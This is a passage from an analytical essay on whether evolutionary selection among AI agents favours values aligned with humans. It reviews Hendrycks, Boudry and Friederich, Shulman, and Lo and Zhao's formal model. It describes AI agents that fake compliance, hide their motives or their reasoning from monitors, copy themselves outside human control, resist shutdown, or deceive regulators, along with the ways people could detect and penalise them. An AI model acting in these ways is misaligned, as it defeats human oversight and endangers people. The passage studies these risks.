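This explanation supports Hanson where agents can predict the effects of their actions, since such agents no longer need inborn tastes, but it counts against him where reasoning is limited. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes research on learning agents of limited ability, which can do better at a task by pursuing a suitable substitute for the true objective than by pursuing the objective itself. According to work reviewed in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), searching for substitutes should help when environments change or lifetimes are short, among other settings. Hanson expects changing environments to have the opposite effect. His prediction is therefore more plausible for long-lived agents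 that plan far ahead than for copies that exist for an hour. Even a far-sighted agent need not value descendants for their own sake, because it could multiply first and pursue some other goal later.

### Colonists at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out one environment in detail, the edge of a civilisation that is spreading between the stars. In his model a colony grows on the resources of one star and then launches "seeds" towards others. The first seed to reach an unoccupied star gets it, because nobody enforces property rights there. A colony can expect this many of its seeds to survive the journey:

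surviving seeds = resources ÷ (cost per seed × launches needed per survivor)

"Resources" here means what is left after the colony has built its launching facility. At the front of the expansion, the number of surviving seeds has to settle at one. If it were higher, some colonists could launch a little earlier or fly a little further and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead of everyone else, and their descendants would become the new front.

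Suppose a lineage at the front diverts a tenth of its resources for seeds to art or comfort. It averages 0.9 surviving seeds per colony, so after 50 journeys only about one two-hundredth of the lineage is left, even if nobody attacks it. Its colonies could compensate by growing for longer before they launch, but their seeds would then arrive after the best stars were taken. The colonists who remain at the front are those who care most about staying there, and Hanson compares their advance to a wildfire.

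Most of the settled volume would eventually lie far behind the front, so the values of those who drop back matter more than the leaders'. Hanson assumes that stragglers keep their ancestors' preferences. They would hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations, although each generation would care a little less about being close to it and stay longer at each star. He leaves possible drift in the stragglers' preferences to later research. He also allows for a second, slower wave of colonists with quite different values, living on what the first wave left behind. If this wave moved at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would reach less than half the volume.

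The forecast also depends on how far colonists travel on each journey. *Space races* points out that colonists in Hanson's model make short journeys, so selection has many generations to act on. If a civilisation covered the same distance in a few long flights, selection would have far less opportunity to change its colonists.

### Copies that act as one

Agents that compete fiercely with strangers may still have good reason to help their own copies. Under a rule named after the biologist William Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative when

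*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Biologists call this kin selection. For human siblings *r* is one half, so *b* must be more than twice *c*. For identical copies *r* is one, so *b* only has to be more than *c*. If a copy gives up two future copies so that its twin can make three more, the lineage grows by one. Selection would not favour the same sacrifice between siblings. The gain has to come from new resources or from other lineages, because the lineage does not grow if the extra copies only displace other copies of the same agent.

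Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects very large advantages for superorganisms, by which he means groups of related emulated minds whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Human workers tire, get bored and sleep, but an emulated worker could save its state when it is sharpest, and its employer could start a copy from that state for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take under an hour, if the copies accept deletion. At subsistence wages, even a modest gain would let a lineage outbid others for computers. If output tripled and the number of copies rose in proportion, the lineage would grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population within nine generations.

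Shulman argues that some people already have the necessary values. A soldier may be willing to die for her country, and some people might regard the deletion of a copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Even self-interest could lead to such values. An agent that cares equally about two future copies of itself will usually get more of what it wants if those copies care equally about each other, so it has a reason to train them to do so.

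In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts part of Shulman's argument on a small scale. All the workers at one kind of task may well be copies of a single, intensively trained mind, which will make it easier for them to agree on values. But copies that have adapted to different jobs may not be able to merge what they learned easily, and one template for all jobs may be worse at each of them than a specialist. Contracts could also secure most of the gains without self-sacrifice. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computers. Society would need property rights in any case, to stop copies of one mind from robbing or enslaving copies of another. Hanson adds that species and human organisations share values closely in small groups and much less in large ones. His reply is convincing against a single superorganism that fills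 the world, but less so against many smaller ones, each with its own line of work.

### Would cooperation extend to outsiders?

Kin selection gives copies no reason to help anyone outside their lineage, and loyalty within the lineage can make it more dangerous. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. This would be a disaster for people who each want to survive, but a superorganism might accept the losses because it could soon replace the dead with new copies. Shulman also thinks rival superorganisms could enforce treaties through joint inspection teams, but such treaties would rest on mutual advantage and would not require concern for the weak.

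Beren Millidge makes a broader case for cooperation in his December 2025 talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values*. He notes that human kindness evolved under the kind of competition that many people expect to destroy it, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who do not. Plankton also compete harshly, yet many kinds survive, because when one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. But Millidge concedes that AI systems may not meet the conditions that produced human values. People follow rules such as "thou shalt not steal" partly because they cannot work out in each case whether theft would benefit them. Agents with enough computing power might do the calculation every time and cooperate only while it benefited them.

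Several readers of Millidge's talk objected that cooperation among machines need not include people. One compared the machines to companies, which can trade and build reputations although nobody values them for their own sake. Another pointed to how humans have treated other species. Concern for humans may even put an agent at a disadvantage. Carlsmith observes that agents committed to protecting frail humans have a vulnerability that their rivals lack, and Hendrycks expects selection to favour AI systems that behave selfishly towards humans.

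Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, is more hopeful. Extra resources often bring less and less benefit, so a forager with a large catch loses little by sharing it, and may survive a later bad day because the recipient returns the favour. Vallstrom argues that evolving AI systems would be under the same pressure to cooperate, and that cooperation should increase with wealth. The experiments he cites have mixed results. When people may divide a sum of money as they please, they give away a smaller share as the sum grows. His mechanism also works only between partners that can help each other, so humans would benefit only while they had something to offer.

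Cooperation among copies of a model is weak evidence about how they would treat outsiders. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) explains that when one model plays every part in a game, an agent that responds to the stakes may produce the same pattern of play as one that follows a fixed rule. Its experiments therefore also had models play with scripted partners and with other models.

### What the predictions depend on

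The forecasts differ in how much they need scarcity, unlimited copying and stable conditions.

| Favoured outcome | Scarcity | Unlimited copying | Stable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced minds, or nothing but work (Bostrom) | Decides whether others die out or only fall behind | Needed to bring incomes down to subsistence | Needed only in part |
| Wanting descendants (Hanson) | Not needed | Not needed, if some lineages can still outgrow others | Not needed, but selection must last a long time |
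| Expansion above all (Hanson) | Only of unclaimed stars | Needed at the frontier | Essential |
| Loyalty to one's copies (Shulman) | Makes small advantages decisive | Essential, together with free deletion | Helpful, because one template stays useful |

Bostrom's and Shulman's forecasts depend most on scarcity, because an agent with income to spare can keep its hobbies or refuse deletion and still survive. Assadi observes that countries now keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He doubts that this freedom will last because, like Bostrom, he thinks population growth could eventually push incomes back to subsistence.

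Stable conditions matter most for predictions about space colonisation. Hanson's colonisation model holds technology fixed because discovery may end once physical laws are well known and engineers have explored most designs. Bostrom's argument about workers depends less on stability, because an agent that wastes nothing has an advantage under almost any technology. It would depend more on stability if play helped agents adapt to new tasks, since a changing economy would then reward some play.

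A limit on copying could keep incomes above subsistence and deny superorganisms their main advantage. It could also restrain colonists at the frontier if it applied to every launch. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) writes that the behaviour of future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. But his prediction about the desire for descendants would hold under most such limits. If a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour agents good at gaining influence over it. If an autocrat decided, selection would favour agents that gained his approval. This selection would end only if no lineage could obtain more copies than another by any means, including persuasion.

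## Can human choice over which systems survive keep their values aligned?

People currently decide which AI systems to copy, fund and retire, so a system spreads mostly by winning human approval. This could keep agents' values close to human ones if people can tell helpful systems from those that only look helpful, and if the systems need what people give them. Hendrycks expects competition to defeat human control. Boudry and a fellow philosopher, Simon Friederich, reply that human selection of AI systems resembles breeding, which is quite unlike selection in the wild. In Lo and Zhao's model, either outcome is possible.

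### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, he concludes, the most influential agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. Even if some developers built altruistic agents, others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

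He expects selection to become dominant because companies and militaries compete. Suppose a company has an AI system write its advertisements from detailed instructions, and a manager checks the results. After a year without a correction, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company just asks for a new campaign. Later it gives the system a bank account and the power to hire. Each step saves money, and companies that refuse to take it fall behind their competitors. Once AI systems also develop their own successors, people have less influence over the next generation.

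Hendrycks sees a precedent in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep-learning systems can do far more, but their developers do not fully understand them, and language models have acquired abilities that nobody planned. Developers accepted this loss of transparency to gain performance. The precedent shows that competition can outweigh a safety property, but not that buyers would choose an unsafe system over an equally capable safe one, since the older programs could not do most of what deep-learning systems can do.

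The premise about selfishness concerns traits that help an agent spread, whether or not it intends to. An agent that its owner can easily switch off is less likely to last than one built into the owner's daily operations. An agent that gains resources and influence can do its job better, so more people adopt it. An agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, because people reward answers they believe to be true. Selfish agents would also take more control from people, who would then be less able to limit selection.

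Hendrycks considers several reasons why evolved agents might still treat people well. He argues that reciprocity would fail once people had as little to offer AI systems as ravens have to offer people, and that kin selection would favour other AI systems. Moral reasoning would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for humans, and agents act on them. An agent that became a utilitarian might decide to replace humans with beings that turn energy into pleasure more efficiently. But he allows that unprecedented worldwide coordination could end the competitive struggle and stop natural selection.

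### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He needs only Lewontin's three conditions to show that selection will act on AI, but his claim that it produces selfishness depends on selection being blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from reproducing.

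The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats evolutionary processes as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Boudry and Friederich place AI development far from the standard Darwinian case, mainly because intelligent people choose what to keep. Designers also introduce changes deliberately, often in large leaps, and companies borrow one another's improvements.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this criterion, AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild against other language models. The danger would come if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision and passing on variations. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave threat. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026),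 Boudry argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

However, domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army that selected the most lethal AI systems would be domesticating them in the same sense. Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless market competition need not produce selfish agents, because consumers and developers still do the selecting. This shows that selfishness does not follow from competition alone. But a company under pressure may want an agent that deceives regulators, and human control of reproduction would then spread the trait that Hendrycks fears.

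Hendrycks also suggests that an intelligent agent could learn how people select among systems and then hide its motives from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would already have to be selfish to do this, so the argument assumes its conclusion. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, it would have to increase slightly in each generation without designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

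This reply works against agents that plot, but deceptive behaviour can also spread among agents that have no plans. Suppose one variant of an assistant reports every flaw in its work and another leaves out the flaws that users cannot detect. If users rate the second more highly and developers copy what users like, omission spreads even though neither variant was trying to survive. Designers may notice and correct it, as breeders would if a dog began to bite, but their success depends on how well they can observe the trait.

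### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios, a distinction nearly the same as that between domestic and feral animals. It draws on biology and decades of digital evolution experiments, according to the abstract of their April 2026 paper, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve.

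Researchers already breed parts of AI systems. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes programs that improve the instructions given to language models by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. In another project, AutoML-Zero, researchers evolved short programs built from basic mathematical operations until the programs rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. In these cases, people set the tests and the programs stay confined.

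Even so, Müller and colleagues think breeding can go wrong. As systems grow more complex, breeders have to judge them by their phenotype, meaning what they do rather than how they work inside. Tests of behaviour easily miss rare failures. If an agent does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If the breeder then made a million copies, all of them would inherit the fault, and they would produce about ten catastrophes if each performed one task.

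Selecting for intelligence makes it harder to keep systems' values aligned. Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between a system's usefulness and people's ability to control it. A breeder who keeps the agents that solve the hardest problems will tend to keep those whose solutions she could not have foreseen, so her tests must cover behaviour she has not imagined. Dog breeders never faced this difficulty. The NESS (2026) notes in a commentary on the paper that humans have not yet bred an animal more intelligent than themselves, and that an AI system bred that way might develop behaviour nobody selected for. Müller says in a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that biological evolution gives reason to expect evolving AI systems to be especially hard to control.

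Breeding could also lead to the ecosystem scenario. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it comes from evolution or from training, gives an agent leverage over people. The agent might use this leverage to gain further abilities, such as copying itself with heritable variation. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction between the two scenarios useful but say regulators cannot apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

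### Cowen's request for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (April 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered only verbal arguments. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and that someone who puts the probability of doom above 80 per cent should build one. He wanted the model to include two assumptions.

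One was that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, so AI will evolve to please people, at least for a while. Cowen doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, any more than they want ruthless employees. The other was that people can make contracts with AI systems. In economic theory, an employer can often get the best possible result from a worker indifferent to risk by tying pay to results. Workers who dislike risk do less than the ideal amount, but usually still a fair amount. If AI systems did no useful work, people might stop investing in them.

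Both assumptions favour human influence, but each relies on people having good information. Flattery can please users, and a contract can reward only results that the employer can judge. A model used to answer Cowen therefore has to include how accurately people can tell real help from imitations of it.

### When helping humans pays

Lo and Zhao published such a model in November 2026. Each AI instance either performs a service for humans, which uses up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have used to copy itself, or uses all its resources for copying. They call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed. Members of a lineage inherit a probability of acting in the aligned way, and in a large lineage this probability equals the share of members that do so.

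In most generations, a self-directed instance leaves *m* copies and an aligned one leaves *m*(1 − *c*). But each generation has a probability *p* of a shock that disables every instance at once, such as a fault in their shared parameters or a power failure. People then restore aligned instances with probability *s* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. A lineage may also be able to restore some instances without people.

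If people restored both kinds equally often, aligned behaviour would always die out. It might make humanity richer and better able to maintain computers, but self-directed lineages would benefit too, without giving anything up to produce those benefits. Contrary to Butler's hope, dependence on humans is therefore not enough to make machines kind; humans also have to favour the machines that help them.

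With targeted restoration, aligned behaviour works like insurance. Suppose shocks come once in 20 generations, helping uses a tenth of an instance's resources, and *m* is 2. Suppose also that people restore every aligned instance and no self-directed one, and that the lineage cannot restore itself.

| Aligned share of the lineage | Copies per instance in a normal generation | Copies per instance in a shock | Average copies | Long-run log growth |
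|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.90 | Extinct at the first shock |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.1 | 1.89 | 0.534 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.5 | 1.83 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.0 | 1.76 | 0.558 |

The wholly self-directed lineage leaves the most copies on average, but the first shock wipes it out. Because growth compounds, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, which in this case is the one that helps humans half the time. This can happen without any instance understanding that helping humans benefits its lineage.

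### The two thresholds

Write *R* for the lineage's own capacity to restore instances, divided by the capacity that people provide. Without rewards in normal times, selection favours this aligned share:

aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *R*)/(2*s* − 1)

The share equals the result, limited to the range from zero to one. The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are frequent and helping takes little. The other term reduces it, because self-directed instances sometimes get restored by mistake and because the lineage can partly look after itself.

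Setting the share to zero gives two thresholds. Even if *R* is zero, humans must target more accurately than

((1 − *p*)*c* + *p*) / ((1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*)

for any aligned behaviour to survive. In the example above, this is 74 per cent. And even if humans target perfectly, aligned behaviour disappears once *R* reaches *p*/((1 − *p*)*c*), or 0.53 in the example. An agent need not be independent of people to lose its reason to help them. If shocks come once in 50 generations instead, people need an accuracy of 86 per cent, and a lineage with a fifth of the human capacity for restoration has no incentive to help.

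Paying agents in normal times can change this picture. If people give the instances they favour an extra reward worth a fraction *B* of their normal resources, full alignment is best whenever

(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*

With 90 per cent targeting accuracy, a reward of 12.5 per cent offsets a 10 per cent loss from providing a service. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with targeting accuracy in place of relatedness. The condition also supports Cowen's point about contracts, because a large enough reward can sustain aligned behaviour even when disasters are rare.

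Without such pay, evolution can remove the incentive in two ways. One is that a lineage might spend resources on its own backups. Suppose people target their help with 90 per cent accuracy and can restore one copy for each instance they help. If aligned behaviour takes 10 per cent of a lineage's resources, it yields eight restored copies per unit of resources given up. The most successful lineage then spends nothing on backups if they yield fewer than eight copies per unit, but stops helping people altogether if they yield more. A modest improvement in backup technology could therefore end the aligned behaviour abruptly.

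The AI population might also outgrow humans' capacity to help it. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance can expect less help as the population grows, and *R* rises without any new technology. A lineage that starts with *R* at 0.05 would cross the threshold of 0.53 after growing about elevenfold. Shocks may shrink the population and bring aligned behaviour back for a time, but if the lineage can keep growing without human help, that behaviour eventually disappears permanently.

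### Who pays for the checking

Accurate targeting takes work, because someone must examine what AI systems do and withhold help from those that behave badly. People who skip this work still benefit from the well-behaved systems that others have encouraged. Lo and Zhao therefore let humans evolve too, with one type that makes the effort to target its help and another that helps AI systems at random.

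If both types share the benefits equally, the careful type always grows more slowly and disappears, and aligned behaviour then disappears from the AI population. If careful people keep part of the benefit for themselves, they can survive, but only if there are enough of them. In the earlier example, suppose a careful person makes the right choice 95 per cent of the time and everyone else does so half the time. More than 54 per cent of people must then be careful before selection favours any aligned behaviour. Below this level, checking puts careful people at a disadvantage because it brings them no private benefit. Above it, more checking makes AI systems more helpful, which makes checking more worthwhile.

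The biology here is hard to take literally, because human generations are so much longer than those of AI models that inherited differences between people would change too slowly to matter much. But the free-rider problem does not depend on inheritance. Companies can drop expensive checks within a year if their competitors do. They can also agree to share the cost, or have a government impose it, but Lo and Zhao leave such institutions out.

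### Enough help to survive

Selection may favour some aligned behaviour but too little to keep humanity alive. Lo and Zhao assume that human population growth depends on AI activity as follows:

human growth = growth without AI + exposure × (benefit × aligned share − harm × self-directed share)

Exposure rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If exposure can rise without limit, humans survive in the long run only if the aligned share exceeds harm ÷ (benefit + harm). If self-directed activity does half as much harm per unit as aligned activity does good, the aligned share must exceed one third.

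In the earlier example, where shocks occur in one generation in 20 and the penalty is 10 per cent, the accuracy people need depends on how well the lineage can restore itself.

| Self-restoration relative to human restoration (*R*) | Accuracy needed for any aligned behaviour | Accuracy needed for an aligned share of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 84% | Impossible |
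| 0.5 | 99% | Impossible |
| 0.6 | Impossible | Impossible |

At *R* = 0.2, some AI systems could keep helping people indefinitely while the human population declined to nothing. This could happen only if the AI population could also outgrow humanity without human help. An observer who saw the helpful systems might wrongly conclude that the arrangement was safe.

A lineage that cannot restore itself is less dangerous. If it harmed humans enough to shrink their population, fewer people would be left to repair it, so the next shocks would shrink it too, and people would then face less harm. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the AI population collapses, humans recover, and the AI population starts to grow again. Complete dependence on human repair therefore gives humans some protection against extinction, even when the aligned share is too low for steady growth.

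When AI can restore itself and human capacity grows with the human population, the result may depend on luck. More people can provide more restoration, which makes aligned behaviour more advantageous and helps the human population grow. Decline reinforces itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shocks occurred, and in 52 per cent the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations. In their example of a run that went well for humans, five shocks occurred during the first human generation, compared with one in their example of a run that went badly. The early shocks held back the AI population while people built up their capacity to help.

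### Penalties and their side effects

Besides offering rewards and repairs, people can refuse to deploy systems they judge to be self-directed, or deny them computing power. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty that removes a fraction of an instance's copies. They leave out shocks and rewards and let four types compete. The self-directed type ignores human wishes, and the compliant type actually helps people. The display type spends resources to look compliant while remaining self-directed, and the escape type spends resources to copy itself outside the channels that people control.

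In their example, compliance reduces the number of copies an instance leaves by 10 per cent, display by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the instances that use neither display nor escape. The table shows the copies each type leaves, as a fraction of what an unpenalised self-directed instance would leave.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Favoured type |
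|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Selection favours honest compliance only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A lighter penalty does not outweigh what instances lose by helping. A heavier one falls too hard on honest instances that evaluators misjudge, while the fakers avoid it. If evaluators erred in three cases out of ten, no penalty would work, because as it rose, display would overtake compliance before compliance overtook self-direction. If display carried a handicap of 20 per cent instead of 15, any penalty above 12 per cent would work. In this model, making deception harder works better than punishing failure more severely.

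Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which trainers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. This fits the prediction about display, although the change came from training, not from some models being copied more than others.

Control also requires people who can manage without AI, since someone who depends on a system can hardly threaten to withdraw it. In a further version of the model, people who keep this independence have fewer offspring in normal times but survive when AI fails. The advantage of independence therefore shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose independence reduces a person's offspring by 30 per cent, control over AI requires 40 per cent of people to be independent, and 50 AI generations pass in each human generation. If AI fails once in 100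 AI generations, selection keeps everyone independent. If it fails once in 500, only 32 per cent remain independent, and humans lose control.

### When the restrictions end

A population that has passed every test may still change when people lose control of replication. If the tests favoured agents that only appeared compliant, most agents were self-directed all along, and their behaviour shows it once the penalty is gone. If the tests favoured honest compliance, the agents remain helpful at first, but selection now depends on the remaining rewards. If the variant that grows fastest under the new conditions is already present, it eventually dominates, whatever starting mixture the period of control produced. Earlier control prevents this only if it eliminated that variant completely and nothing reintroduces it.

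Without targeted help, aligned agents quickly become rarer relative to self-directed ones. If helping reduces an agent's fitness by 5 per cent and shocks are rare, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed agents falls to about 8 per cent of its original value after 50 AI generations. This takes 25 to 30 years if 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. Any later attempt to restore targeted help would have to start from the few aligned agents left.

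The decline can also be so slow that alignment looks stable. Lo and Zhao simulated 40 generations of selection under a 30 per cent penalty and a reward for aligned behaviour, then removed both but kept targeted restoration. Over the next 50 generations, the mean aligned share stayed at or above 0.87 in all three cases. Yet selection was pushing the share down towards 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20, and the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to those levels. That is three to eleven centuries at two generations a year, or about two to six years at one generation a day.

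Selection is slow here because similar mixtures of behaviour grow at nearly the same rate. In the insurance example, log growth per generation was only 0.0167 higher for the lineage that helped half the time than for the one that always helped. If the faster-growing lineage started as 1% of the combined population, it would need at least 275 generations on average to outnumber the other. Lo and Zhao's separate work on adaptation suggests that learning and redesign could change agents much sooner.

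### What the model leaves out

The insurance argument holds only if copies of one model can behave differently. If every copy takes the same action in a given generation, a lineage cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either complete alignment or none. With perfect targeting and the numbers used above, the lineage then stops helping once *R* exceeds 0.16, compared with 0.53 for copies that act independently. Copies with the same parameters and similar instructions may well behave alike, so the 0.16 threshold could be the more relevant one.

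Targeting individual instances may also be difficult after a shared failure. Lo and Zhao give the example of a software patch that repairs every instance depending on the same parameters. Such a patch would rescue the self-directed copies along with the aligned ones, leaving people little way to reward good behaviour within a lineage. People could still decide which whole lineages to repair, but that is a different kind of selection from the main model's.

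The model also leaves out companies and militaries, which do most of the choosing in practice. A company may restore the system that earns the most, whether or not it has served the public. The model represents Hendrycks's claim that competition will weaken human oversight only indirectly, as poor targeting or greater autonomy, and does not predict how far competition will push either. More capable agents might also anticipate how people will select them or try to influence the institutions that judge them, but the model's agents do neither.

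Lo and Zhao tested how demanding the conditions are by drawing 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. Shocks occurred in between 0.1 and 5 per cent of generations, helping cost between 2 and 50 per cent, and AI systems could not restore themselves. The aligned share exceeded what human survival required in only 2.4 per cent of the draws. With a reward worth 20 per cent of an instance's normal resources, the figure rose to 36 per cent. Without any reward, it reached 99.7 per cent when they assumed more frequent shocks, a lower cost of helping, better targeting and a lower required share together. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not forecasts. The frequency of shocks is especially uncertain because Lo and Zhao have no record of failures that would eliminate every AI instance nobody restored.

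## Could artificial agents keep their values fixed in spite of competition?

An agent usually has a reason to preserve its goals. Brian Tomasik's essay *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* borrows an example from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. An agent that loves books would resist any change that made it enjoy burning them, because its future self would then destroy what it now cares about. People make marriage vows and write company statutes for a similar reason, but they can't copy their minds exactly or return to an earlier state, as artificial agents could. If artificial agents did so reliably, learning and redesign would no longer change their values, whoever controlled their replication. Selection between lineages could still change which values were common, unless agents with different values competed equally well.

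### Exact copies and restored minds

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make lock-in feasible. They think an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They make no claim about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

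Their argument starts with how reliably computers can copy information. Animal reproduction introduces errors, whereas a computer can compare several copies of a file and overwrite any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between yearly checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and with five, about once in 100 million. If a mind took up 10^16 bits and an institution kept 21 copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in a billion years would be below half a per cent. Modern error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with much less duplication. Computers can protect calculations the same way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer.

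Error correction would practically stop accidental mutation, which is one source of new variants for selection to act on. Finnveden and colleagues apply this to computer viruses that might arise without a designer. Living viruses evolve because copying errors keep producing new strains, but error correction would remove that source of new strains in computer viruses. Agents would still come to differ because of their different experiences.

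The calculation assumes that errors strike each copy independently. A meteorite that hits a data centre damages every copy inside, so an institution would have to spread its copies over many sites. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction could then erase them all. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk to humanity from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the chance of lasting a million years would be 37 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems to do much better, because large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by blocking sunlight with dust, and computers can run on nuclear power.

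AI systems also don't age. The economist Bryan Caplan considers the death of leaders by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But removing ageing may make little difference. According to an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

Restoring earlier versions of agents would do more to keep values fixed. An institution that stored its founding values as a complete mind could start a fresh copy, describe a new situation and ask for a ruling, whereas nobody can ask the Bible's authors about technologies they never imagined. The institution could give several copies the same facts in different orders to see whether the briefing affected the ruling. It could also reset agents that did routine work to a tested state as often as it liked.

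### How values can change without any error

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but the program's goals can still change as it learns. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions, and if AI systems resemble people in this, protecting a single file won't preserve their values. Goals also depend on concepts. If an agent whose task is to preserve democracy revises its idea of what a democracy is, its goal will change too.

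Finnveden and colleagues suggest putting important decisions to a vote among copies of an AI with slightly different backgrounds. If experience changes the values of one copy in ten, at random, the changed copies will have a majority among nine voters in about one decision in 1,100. However, an argument that misleads one copy may mislead all nine, because they share the same weaknesses. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore have less-informed copies supervise the better-informed ones and question them about their reasoning. If an argument kept misleading copies, the institution could train weak AI systems to recognise it and keep it away from everyone else. In the extreme case, it could halt progress in philosophy and technology altogether.

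They consider their case solid on the preservation of information and somewhat less certain on the prevention of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which is compatible with complete technological stagnation. Stability for trillions of years would require space travel, and so some further technological progress.

### The need for freedom from rivals

This scheme assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic power. Such an institution could forbid rival AI systems, so its own agents would not have to be the most capable, and it could use slow and expensive methods to examine them. It would also have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, matching its strength or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Finnveden and colleagues name alien civilisations as the main exception, because they might already be stronger than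 the institution at first contact.

The same safeguards become handicaps when agents have rivals. Agents that return to a tested state lose what they have learned since, and supervisors use computing power that could have run more workers. An institution that avoids new ideas may also miss a decisive technology. Japan almost completely suppressed firearms while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

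Control over redesign is the hardest safeguard to maintain under competition, because a lineage must keep replacing itself with more capable successors to stay competitive. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argues that an AI system must prove each change to itself correct. If each change carried even a one-in-a-million risk of corrupting the system's goals, a billion changes would produce roughly a thousand failures. Tomasik doubts that such proofs are possible for systems that learn in ways nobody can fully interpret. He adds that competing AI systems may improve themselves quickly even if this makes their goals less secure.

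Competition may favour some carelessness even among agents that want only to spread their own values. Suppose a careful lineage checks its successors so thoroughly that their values never change, but the checks reduce its growth by 5 per cent at each redesign. A careless lineage skips the checks, and 1 per cent of its faithful agents acquire different values each time. After 100 redesigns, only 37 per cent of the careless lineage has the original values, but those agents alone outnumber the entire careful lineage by about 62 to one.

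The careful lineage would win this comparison if its checks reduced growth by less than 1 per cent, or if the changed agents turned against the faithful ones. Carelessness is also far more dangerous for a single agent, whose values could be permanently lost through one failure, than for a large population, which can survive some failures. Agents are likely to be most tempted to skip checks when new resources or new kinds of mind become available, because speed then brings the largest gains and successors are hardest to verify.

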